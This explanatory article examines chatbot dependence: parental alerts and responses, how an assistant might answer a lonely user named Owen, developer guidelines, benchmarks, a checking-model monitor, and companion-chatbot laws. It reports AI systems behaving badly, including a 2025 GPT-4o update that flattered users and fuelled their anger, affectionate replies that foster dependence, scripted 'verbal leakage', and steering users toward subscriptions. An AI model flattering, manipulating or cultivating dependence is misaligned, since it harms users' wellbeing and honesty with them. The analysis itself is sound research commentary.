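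Alerts are the exception to this privacy. If software detects signs of serious self-harm, trained staff review the case and may notify the parent by text, email or phone notification, sharing only what they think the parent needs to help. OpenAI extended alerts in July 2026 to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence, as Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). In August it added alerts about eating disorders, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

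A test published in October 2026 suggests that parents should not rely on ChatGPT's alerts to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from the children's media group Common Sense Media discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations did. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total.

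OpenAI disputes the test. It says alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended before alerts were active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none received a timely alert. The institute gets some of its funding from the industry, including companies whose products it tests. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links accounts on the night she gets worried may get no alerts that night.

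Teenagers can also easily end up in the adult version. Testers who had registered as adults stayed in it for days, even after telling the chatbot they were 13.

### How alerts could change what a teenager types

Alerts may affect a teenager even if they never trigger one. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, give the example of a parent who turns on location tracking but never looks at it. The child may still avoid certain places because the parent could look.

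Aks and colleagues use such cases to argue that the field took Stattin and Kerr's findings too far, by treating supervision as useful only when parents learn something from it. In three studies that checked, greater parental knowledge explained between 6% and 34% of the link between monitoring and how well children did. That range omits results in which the link through knowledge and the rest of the link ran in opposite directions. Among 3,998 American high-school students, those whose parents monitored more used more drugs and alcohol once parents' knowledge was held constant, though parents may have been watching them because of the drugs. Being watched can probably change behaviour by itself, but not always for the better.

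A girl who knows that a chatbot alerts her parents may stop asking it for dieting tricks, as her parents would want. She may also stop telling it that she wants to die, or tell another chatbot that alerts nobody. Under the disclosure rule described earlier, an alert makes telling the truth riskier for anyone who dreads their parents' reaction.

Suppose 100 teenagers with linked accounts would tell ChatGPT about self-harm, but 20 of them keep quiet or go elsewhere because they know about the alerts. If the alerts catch 80% of the rest, parents hear about 64 teenagers. If the alerts catch 10%, parents hear about eight, fewer than the 20 who stopped telling ChatGPT. The numbers are invented, but this example shows how an alert that seldom works can be worse than none. Parents may also take the lack of an alert as a sign that their child is safe.

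Parents can reduce the loss by explaining precisely what the link does. A teenager who wrongly believes her mother reads every word has more reason to open a second account than one who knows her mother would hear only about an emergency. It also helps to agree in advance on what would happen after an alert, for example that the mother will come and sit with her and won't take the phone away as punishment.

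### A mother finds the hidden chats

Ruth borrows her 14-year-old daughter Ella's laptop to print a train ticket and finds six weeks of conversations with Kai, a character on a companion app. Most took place after midnight on school nights. Ella has told Kai that her friends no longer save her a seat at lunch. Nothing in the chats suggests self-harm, sexual content or contact with a stranger. Ruth and Ella are invented. No trial has compared the responses discussed below, so the predictions about them are judgements drawn from the research above.

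| Ruth's response | Likely effect on safety | Likely effect on what Ella tells her later |
|---|---|---|
| Confiscate the laptop and phone indefinitely | Ella sleeps tonight, but loses Kai and contact with any remaining friends at once | She learns that being found out costs her everything, and has more reason to hide the next app |
| Say nothing and keep reading | Ruth might spot danger early, but Ella stays up and Ruth can't mention what she knows | Little changes until Ella finds out, and then she may trust her mother much less |
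| Explain a night-time limit and leave the afternoons alone | Ella gets more sleep, and Ruth has to rely on her for what happens in the day | She has lost less by being found out, so telling looks less risky |

Confiscation is the hardest of the three to judge from the research because it is neither a standing rule nor psychological control, such as the use of guilt or coldness. A parent can take a laptop away kindly. But if Ruth does it in anger on the night of the discovery, she combines a sudden loss with anger, the reaction that seems to help least.

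Covert reading has an advantage, because Ella might write to Kai what she would never say aloud. But if Ruth asks about lunch out of the blue, Ella may guess that Ruth has read her messages, and if Ruth doesn't ask, the reading has helped nobody.

The explained limit is the best choice here, mainly because the known harm happens at night. Ruth waits until the next afternoon and apologizes before setting the limit: "I saw some of your chats with Kai when I was printing my ticket. I read more than I should have, and I'm sorry. You've been up past one on school nights, so from tonight all our phones and laptops stay in the kitchen after ten, mine included. Let's see how it's going at the end of the month." She doesn't call Ella addicted or ask her to explain Kai.

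Ella can argue about the details, and Ruth should give way where she can. Half past ten at weekends is a small concession, but Ella's sleep on school nights is not negotiable. A kitchen rule also covers every app, whereas ChatGPT's quiet hours would not cover Kai.

If Ella fetches the laptop at midnight on Wednesday, Ruth takes it back to the kitchen and goes to bed, without adding a lecture or a week's ban. This restriction is reactive, but it enforces a rule Ella already knows, and Geurts and colleagues think this may work differently from an order given without a prior rule.

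The limit doesn't change what happens at lunch. Ruth could drive Ella to see a cousin on Saturday, or offer to speak to her form teacher if Ella wants that. She can ask how school was without pressing for details, and she should expect the answer to be "fine" for some time. If Ella mentions Kai without being asked, Ruth should listen first, even if she dislikes what she hears.

If the chats had contained a suicide plan or signs of delusion, Ruth should have got help that night, just as an adult's relatives should. If an adult had been pressing Ella for pictures, Ruth should have kept the messages and gone to the police. Ruth might be right to check more closely for a while afterwards, but she should normally tell Ella that she is doing it and when it will stop.

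At the end of the month, Ruth looks at whether Ella gets up for school, how lunchtimes are going and whether the two of them are still talking. If the laptop has been in the kitchen every night and Ella is still exhausted, the chats probably weren't the main reason she was awake, and Ruth should take her to a doctor.

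## What an assistant should say to someone who relies on it heavily

Ella writes to Kai after midnight, and the man with the tablet complains about his partner at one in the morning. Everyone who might talk to them is asleep, so only the chatbot replies. Its developer largely decides how it replies, through training and written instructions.

Suppose Owen moved to a new city for a job last spring and has talked to a general-purpose assistant most evenings since. One night, after describing a bad meeting, he types, "You're the only one I talk to now."

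### Whether to raise the matter, and when

Owen brought up being alone himself, so the assistant is freer to discuss it. If he had not, his long evenings of chatbot use would not justify a remark, because heavy use by itself is poor evidence of harm.

His message may be a joke or an exaggeration after a bad day, or he may have stopped answering his friends months ago. An assistant that keeps some record of earlier conversations can better judge which is true. OpenAI gives ChatGPT "safety summaries" that help it recognise risks building up across conversations, though OpenAI describes them as a way to spot harmful intent, not loneliness. An assistant without such a record can ask him.

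Timing affects how people take the remark. Researchers who tested tools for cutting social media use found that an interruption provoked reactance when it didn't suit what the user was doing. A comment about Owen's social life would be intrusive if he were halfway through a job application, but relevant if he had just said that he talks to nobody else.

### Four replies to one message

| Reply | What the assistant might write |
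|---|---|
| Affection | "That means so much to me. I look forward to our evenings too, and I'll always be here. Tell me more." |
| Blunt warning | "You have become dependent on me. You should stop using me for company and talk to real people." |
| Cold referral | "I'm an AI and can't provide emotional support. Please contact a mental health professional." |
| Warm and honest | "That sounds lonely, and I'm glad it helps to talk. I'm an AI, though, so I can't meet you for a drink or notice if you go quiet. Who did you talk to before you moved? If there's someone you miss, we could write them two lines now." |

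The affectionate reply is untrue, since no assistant spends the day waiting for Owen. It also gives him a reason to come back tomorrow without encouraging him to phone anyone. The blunt warning may be correct, but the assistant can't know that from one sentence, and Owen can respond by arguing about the word "dependent".

The cold referral sensibly points him towards people, but it doesn't make him readier to contact them. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. Someone with that fear may well take a curt referral as proof that he is a burden even to a machine. The team also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential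 in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues therefore want chatbots to act as a bridge to people by making the user readier to take a helpful step. The same reasoning applies to Owen, though he is not in crisis.

In the warm reply, the assistant asks who he used to talk to, because the word "now" in his message suggests that there was somebody else. It offers a one-minute step that he can easily decline. It also tells him that it would not notice if he disappeared, which he may not enjoy hearing.

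This reply would be wrong if Owen had moved to get away from a violent family, or if the person he used to talk to had died. The assistant therefore asks who he has in his life before it suggests contacting anyone. If he says there is nobody, it could instead help him find somewhere to go, such as a five-a-side game on Tuesdays.

### Politeness lowers resistance but can bore people

No trial has compared these four replies, but *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how people react when a chatbot corrects them. The experiment gave 158 American adults, recruited online, two imaginary situations each. One involved a choice that affected only the participant, such as what to eat or when to go to bed, and the other a choice that affected society, such as whether to fly or vote. Participants told the chatbot they meant to do the less advisable thing, and GPT-4o then wrote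 a one- or two-sentence correction in one of three styles.

In the direct style, the chatbot told the person what not to do and what to do instead. In the polite style, it made a suggestion, often beginning with words like "have you considered". In the third style, "verbal leakage", it seemed to let its disapproval slip out, with an "um" or an "I mean", and then corrected itself with something milder.

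Participants rated the messages from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also described in their own words how the message had affected their plans. A researcher who did not know which style each participant had seen sorted the answers.

| | Direct (51 people) | Polite (55) | Verbal leakage (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
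| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Made them stop and think | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing no effect on their plans | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers saying they would change their plans | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Participants found polite messages the most persuasive, and felt the least anger and the least threat to their freedom when reading them. The three styles did not differ significantly in how much they made people stop and think. One person who got the direct style wrote, "I don't want a technological parent", and wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that the chatbot was right.

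Participants found the polite chatbot boring. They called it "bland", "generic" and "monotone", and one expected to forget the message. Some wanted it to be firmer. Verbal leakage was livelier, and several people compared it to a sarcastic friend. But it also made some feel ashamed, including one participant who said they would probably be too upset to eat. Developers can't assume that a lonely user will find teasing funny.

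These results favour the warm reply over the blunt warning, but less strongly than it appears from the table. Even the polite messages scored below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. In the examples Cox and colleagues print, the polite messages are also longer and often include a reason, such as health or a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct ones only give an order. Participants may have been responding to the reason as much as to the politeness. In the stories, participants had already decided to change, which made them more like someone who has asked for help cutting down than like Owen. They were also describing what they would do in an invented situation.

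An older experiment that Cox and colleagues cite suggests a way to be frank without being bossy. People felt less threatened, and complied more often, when a direct request came with a reminder that they were free to refuse than when they got a direct request alone or a polite one. An assistant could tell Owen, "I think you'd feel better with one other person to talk to. That's up to you, of course."

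### What a month of affection does

Cox and colleagues' participants each read two corrections, whereas Owen gets replies every evening. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to versions of the chatbot that differed in how hard it tried to form a relationship.

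To make the versions, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with relationship-seeking, called a "steering vector", and added or subtracted measured amounts of it. At a setting of +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier chats.

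At first people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood. At the end, they were nearly 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting grew over the four weeks, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

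The month brought no measurable benefit to wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. Average emotional health was the same for people using relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and the data rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. People felt slightly more cheerful just after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this effect shrank over the month.

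Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the questionnaires again a month later. The people who had discussed personal matters every weekday were no worse off than these one-time users, while the politics group was a little better off. Discussing personal matters may therefore have kept people from improving without harming them. But the researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

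The single conversation had no detectable effect on people's wellbeing or their wish for AI companionship a month later. One affectionate reply to Owen would probably do little, but the effect may be different if a developer trains its model to send one every evening.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern, or one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The researchers measured wanting as sadness at parting, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so some may just have been sorry that the study was ending. The pattern is also much milder than being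 unable to get through an evening alone.

Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, at about +0.5, and people found the most effusive version off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about +0.3, close to that peak. Coldness had a drawback too. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

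This trial is the best evidence against affectionate replies such as "I look forward to our evenings too", but it doesn't count against warm ones such as "That sounds lonely". It increased the chatbot's humour, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment together, so nobody can tell which of them caused the attachment. The warm reply probably encourages much less attachment than the affectionate one.

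In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had personal details about the user and some did not. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had these details. In a pilot, the researchers had noticed the model intensifying the emotion in conversations, so they changed its instructions to stop this. Owen's assistant could also intensify emotion by accident if it responded to a dull meeting as though it were a betrayal.

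### If the user objects

Owen might reply, "Don't start. I come here to get away from people telling me what to do." The assistant should sincerely drop the subject and say, "Fair enough, I'll leave it there. Do you want to go back to the meeting?" Owen's irritation isn't evidence that he has a problem, just as the man's denial wasn't evidence when his partner called him an addict.

Raising the subject again the next evening would show him that the promise was empty. The assistant can reasonably return to it if he mentions something new, such as missing work after a late night, or brings it up himself. Until then, the assistant should stay as friendly as before. An assistant that became less friendly after he refused would be punishing him for refusing, much as parents do when they use psychological control.

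Some people with a real problem will dismiss the subject of their chatbot use and carry on. Relatives get the same response, but they can also watch for signs such as missed mornings. The assistant has only what the user types, which is a reason to keep the user willing to talk openly.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guidelines that separate healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to the distinction between heavy use and over-reliance. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, showed signs of heightened attachment.

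It also gave an example reply to a user who prefers AIs to real people. In it, ChatGPT thanks the user and says that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and that people can surprise and challenge us in ways a screen can't. The reply ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier than talking to people.

Most of this resembles the warm reply to Owen, but the final question is debatable. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor tries not to prompt people for reasons to stay the same, and this question does that. But the answer might reveal what the user is missing, such as somebody who doesn't interrupt. The assistant could then ask when a person last listened to the user like that, which would turn the conversation back towards people.

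OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the guidelines on emotional reliance 50.7% of the time, and the October version 97.6%. The company picked conversations likely to go wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. It estimated that replies breaking these guidelines had fallen by about 80% in real traffic.

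Clinicians who compared replies in 507 difficult conversations judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97.6% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules very consistently, but experts still disagree about which replies are good. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi similarly complains that OpenAI's scores measure whether a reply broke the policy rather than whether it helped the user.

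Later tests use simulated users who keep the conversation going and push the model to misbehave. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance in such a test than the previous version, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that, whatever the user's age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". With users under 18, it must also refuse romantic role-play, must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and should encourage a struggling teenager to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations with teenagers about emotional reliance.

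Anthropic says that Claude should respond with empathy, be honest about its limitations as an AI and consider the user's wellbeing. Its account of these safeguards concentrates on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Less sycophancy should help someone like Owen indirectly, but a model can avoid flattering him and still let him go on talking to no one else.

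Outside researchers have begun to build their own tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 short conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and another model judged the replies. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. The 809 criteria cover subjects as varied as learning, privacy and legal rights, so these averages don't measure how often models fail on emotional reliance. Most of the human experts agreed with the judging model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

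*CompanionBench* (2026) tests models in Chinese and English and distinguishes real support from merely sounding warm. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a psychological questionnaire on how anxious or distant people are in close relationships, then placed some of the models in scenes such as a quarrel between friends. All these tests examine what a model writes, and simulated users can't show whether a real person would become lonelier. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that effects on people can take weeks to appear.

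### A second model that checks the reply

Developers can also have another model check each reply before the user sees it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* proposes this to prevent "parasocial" relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character or performer. After every message, the checking model reads the whole conversation and judges whether such a relationship is forming. Because its answers vary, it does this five times and the system counts the votes.

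*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports a test on 30 conversations written by Claude. Ten showed a one-sided relationship, ten showed a flattering chatbot but no such relationship, and ten showed neither.

| Votes needed to block | One-sided relationships blocked | Flattering conversations wrongly blocked | Other conversations wrongly blocked |
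|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With unanimous votes, the system made no mistakes and usually caught the problem within three messages. But the test was much easier than real life. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the examples probably matched its own idea of a one-sided relationship. Real attachments form over months and involve jokes, sarcasm and long stretches about unrelated things like spreadsheets. The system also makes a new decision after every message, so the chance of an error grows as the conversation gets longer. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations would trigger at least one.

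The system flagged one conversation on the user's first message, which ended, "You're the only source I trust now." Owen's message is very similar. Stopping the conversation there would shut him out just after he had confided in the assistant. Checking the assistant's reply makes more sense, because the system could replace "I'll always be here" with something better before Owen saw it. The researchers discuss this but did not test it. Their method also processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, so a company would probably want a smaller model to do the checking.

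### Who benefits from gentle steering

If Owen's assistant keeps mentioning his old friends, he can leave it for a companion app that tells him it loves him. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their extra appeal within a month, which is mildly reassuring. But the participants couldn't switch, and users who can may stay with the app they like best at first. Developers should treat this risk as a reason to make the assistant kind, but not as a reason for it to say nothing, because the same reasoning would let any company defend any amount of flattery by pointing to a worse competitor.

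He might also keep using the chatbot but stop confiding in it. If every mention of loneliness brings the same speech, he will learn not to mention it. The company would then count fewer conversations with signs of attachment and could conclude that its users were doing better, just as the two hours the man admits to could mislead his partner.

A gentle reply turns into flattery when it leaves out whatever the user would rather not hear. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on Sycophancy* that it did not catch this before launch, and lists emotional over-reliance among the dangers. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch. Kirk and colleagues point to a likely cause of such behaviour. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of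 single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing.

The danger is greater when the user describes a quarrel. The man with the tablet can say that his partner nags him without mentioning nine missed school runs. An assistant that takes his side is judging someone it has never heard from. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. The assistant could ask, "What would she say happened?" His answer may be unfair, but he will have had to think about her version. The assistant also should not assume that she is right, because some partners who complain about a person's phone are trying to cut that person off from everyone.

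A counsellor using motivational interviewing could lead Maria to a goal she never chose, and a company's assistant has more opportunity to do this. It talks to millions of people, can record what each responds to, and belongs to a business that profits from some of their choices. An assistant that can draw out Owen's reasons for phoning a friend can just as easily draw out his reasons for renewing his subscription. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for the user's benefit over revenue or time on the product that does the user no good. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and the company would decide what does the user good.

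One practical safeguard is to steer users only in ways that still work when they know about them. The assistant can tell Owen, "I'm asking about your friends because I think you'd be better off with more than me to talk to." The question still works when he knows the reason for it, and he can disagree. Verbal leakage, such as an "um" or an apparent slip, fails this test. A chatbot doesn't blurt things out, so these are scripted to make criticism seem spontaneous, and a user who knew that would have good reason to feel tricked. Affection also fails if its purpose is to keep him subscribed.

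The opposite complaint is that an assistant with a policy against attachment is cold, and that this most hurts people who have nobody else. That is a fair criticism of a cold referral, but less fair of an assistant that keeps talking to Owen every evening, helps him with his meetings and sometimes asks about Tuesday's football. He may keep the assistant as his main company for months and still be better off than with no one. The policy should stop the assistant from encouraging him to need nobody else, but it can still allow him to be fond of the assistant.

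### When the assistant should be direct

If Owen writes that he doesn't want to be here any more, the assistant should ask plainly whether he is thinking of killing himself, rather than ask a tactful question about his old friends. It should also give him the number of a crisis line and urge him to contact someone who can be with him. Ajmani and colleagues note that crisis lines reduce immediate risk but that few people use them when a number appears without context. The assistant should therefore connect the number to what he has just said, ask whether he will ring it now, and keep replying while he decides.

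An assistant should also speak plainly to someone who has delusions. In another of OpenAI's sample replies, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear but tells him that no aircraft can do that, and suggests people he could talk to. A softer reply, such as "I can see why you might think so", would have left the belief unchallenged.

The assistant should also give a straight answer to people who sincerely ask what it is. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants in the trial were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. If Owen asks whether the assistant misses him during the day, it should tell him that it isn't waiting between conversations, even if he hoped for a different answer.

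A sincere question about use may be the hardest case to get right. Suppose that three weeks later Owen asks, "Honestly, am I using you too much?" He has asked for an opinion and has already done some of the thinking, so the assistant could answer directly instead of asking what he thinks, as a counsellor might be tempted to do. It could reply, "From what you've told me, yes. You've skipped football twice to stay in and chat, and you were up until two before your review. I only know what you tell me, so it may help to check that against how work has been going. Do you want to keep one evening free this week?"

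If he had been sleeping well and seeing friends, the assistant should have answered no, without inventing a problem. And if he asks it to tell him whenever he is still typing after midnight, it can just say "It's ten past twelve" without a gentle preamble.

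## Reminders, limits and loss of access on platforms

Owen can ask his assistant to tell him when it is past midnight. The company that runs it could go further and show the time to everybody, make the assistant slower to use, or close the chat at midnight. A stronger measure should change behaviour more, but it also places a greater burden on someone who had no problem. Users can avoid almost any of these measures by opening a different app.

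### What platforms must tell users

New York and California both require companies that offer companion chatbots to remind some users that they are not talking to a person. New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), and California's is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). According to LexBlog, New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026. The New York penalties in the table come from *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

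| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular reminders | Every user | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | At least every three hours |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human |
| Rule for other users | None needed | A notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
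| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California defines a companion chatbot broadly, as a system with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general-purpose assistant like Owen's may therefore count.

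The man with the tablet, who chats from ten at night until two, would see New York's notice at ten and again at one. In California he would get no regular reminder, because he is an adult. Ella would get one there only if the company knew her age and she stayed on for three hours. By OpenAI's figures, few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long at a stretch, so a three-hour rule would seldom trigger a reminder for them. California's law doesn't define how long a pause ends a "continuing" conversation, so a company might restart the count after even a short break.

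The law won't produce much evidence about its reminders either. From July 2027, companies must report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report whether anyone who saw a break reminder took a break.

### Whether "not human" reminders could do harm

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, explained the reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know a companion is an AI but begin to react to it as if it were human, and he expects the interruption to curb their growing attachment.

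Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, doubt this. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine won't tease them or turn the whole school against them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder might therefore encourage the attachment that lawmakers want to prevent.

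Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person might also hurt them. Those who get comfort from a chatbot can feel sad that it isn't human, and a reminder at a low moment could make someone with no other company feel even more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died had expressed that wish in a final message. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that two teenagers who died had both written about "shifting" to another reality. She accepts that outside stress may have driven both their interest in shifting and their use of chatbots.

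These are reasons for caution, not experimental results, and part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest. If a reminder tells users nothing new, it is unclear why it would make them confide more. It could do so only by reminding them of something they had stopped thinking about, which is also how Bores expects it to help. The main disagreement is about what a lonely user feels when reminded, and whether he then becomes less attached or only sadder.

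Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly giving some users a "not human" notice, others a notice of the time, and others neither, then asking about their mood that evening and their attachment a month later. They would need to exclude people at risk of suicide and monitor the rest closely. California puts both messages in one reminder, so the experiment should test the time notice separately. A user absorbed in a conversation may have lost track of the time, but he already knows he is talking to a machine. If the time notice alone helped, platforms could leave out the "not human" notice, which might upset him.

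Companies have some freedom over the wording of the notice. New York's enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, although Higley's article says the notice must also state that the AI cannot feel human emotion.

### Labels on individual replies

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder based on what the chatbot has just written, unlike one that appears every three hours. A browser extension sends each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model, by default one from a different company. The second model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and claims to human feelings. A small label under the reply shows whether it found any, and users can click for an explanation. The extension blocks nothing, and users can pause it.

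Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks. In the first week it flagged problems without showing users the flags, and in the second it showed them. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of the visible flags, compared with 8.7% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week, perhaps because some left the checking to the extension.

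Even these modest results may overstate how well the labels work. The study had no control group, and participants could earn a bonus of up to $40 by rating at least 25 of the labels, so they had a reason to read them that ordinary users lack.

Participants rated 80% of the labels about relying on health or legal advice as helpful, but only 42.4% of those about human-like talk. People who had wanted a supportive conversation were less persuaded by warnings about flattery or claimed feelings. This suggests that many companion users would dismiss such notices, but it doesn't confirm Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's fear, since a label can be unhelpful without being upsetting.

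Some participants also took the extension's "No issues detected" label to mean that the reply was accurate, although it meant only that the second model had found none of the listed problems. Similarly, someone who chats for two and a half hours every night and never sees a break reminder could conclude that his use is fine.

### Making the chatbot more work to use

Designers call deliberate obstacles "friction". In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots with different obstacles and had 24 people write a short paragraph with each of them, with ordinary ChatGPT, and with no AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their sense that the writing was their own at 2.00 with ChatGPT and higher with each of the six chatbots.

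| Obstacle | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|
| The chatbot answers only with questions | 2.25 |
| The user must write at least 20 words and gets about half as many back | 1.92 |
| Each reply is one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Each reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | 1.21 |
| The user must draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| The user must hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |
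| No AI at all | 2.71 |

People also remembered more of their text after using the chatbot that only asked questions (about 78%) than after using ChatGPT (38%). An employee who can no longer write a report alone might benefit from a similar chatbot. But all six versions took longer on average than writing without AI, so he might reasonably doubt that they are worth using.

People found ways round the obstacles. One person met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Others adapted without cheating by sending more messages. When the chatbot's replies were limited to one sentence, people sent about six messages per paragraph, compared with two to ordinary ChatGPT.

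That last result should worry anybody who wants to use friction to shorten late-night conversations, because a chatbot that answers Owen only with questions might keep him talking longer. Chen and Gero were trying to keep people involved in their work, not to make them stop, and they measured nothing about emotional use. They also rejected long waits before a reply because these risked feeling punitive in a short exchange. A five-minute wait might be what Owen needs when he means to be in bed, though he could spend it on another chatbot.

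In social media research that Chen and Gero review, reminders of goals, delays and lockouts reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though they also annoyed people. Someone describing a quarrel to a chatbot is less likely to welcome an interruption than someone scrolling out of habit.

### Limits that users set for themselves

Annoyance should matter less when the user has chosen the restriction, because he gave up the freedom himself. But he can usually lift a limit that he set. He may sincerely want at nine in the evening to stop at midnight, then want to finish the conversation at five past twelve. A platform could let him tighten the limit at once but make him wait until the next day to loosen it. He could still open another app, but he would have to decide to do so instead of just carrying on.

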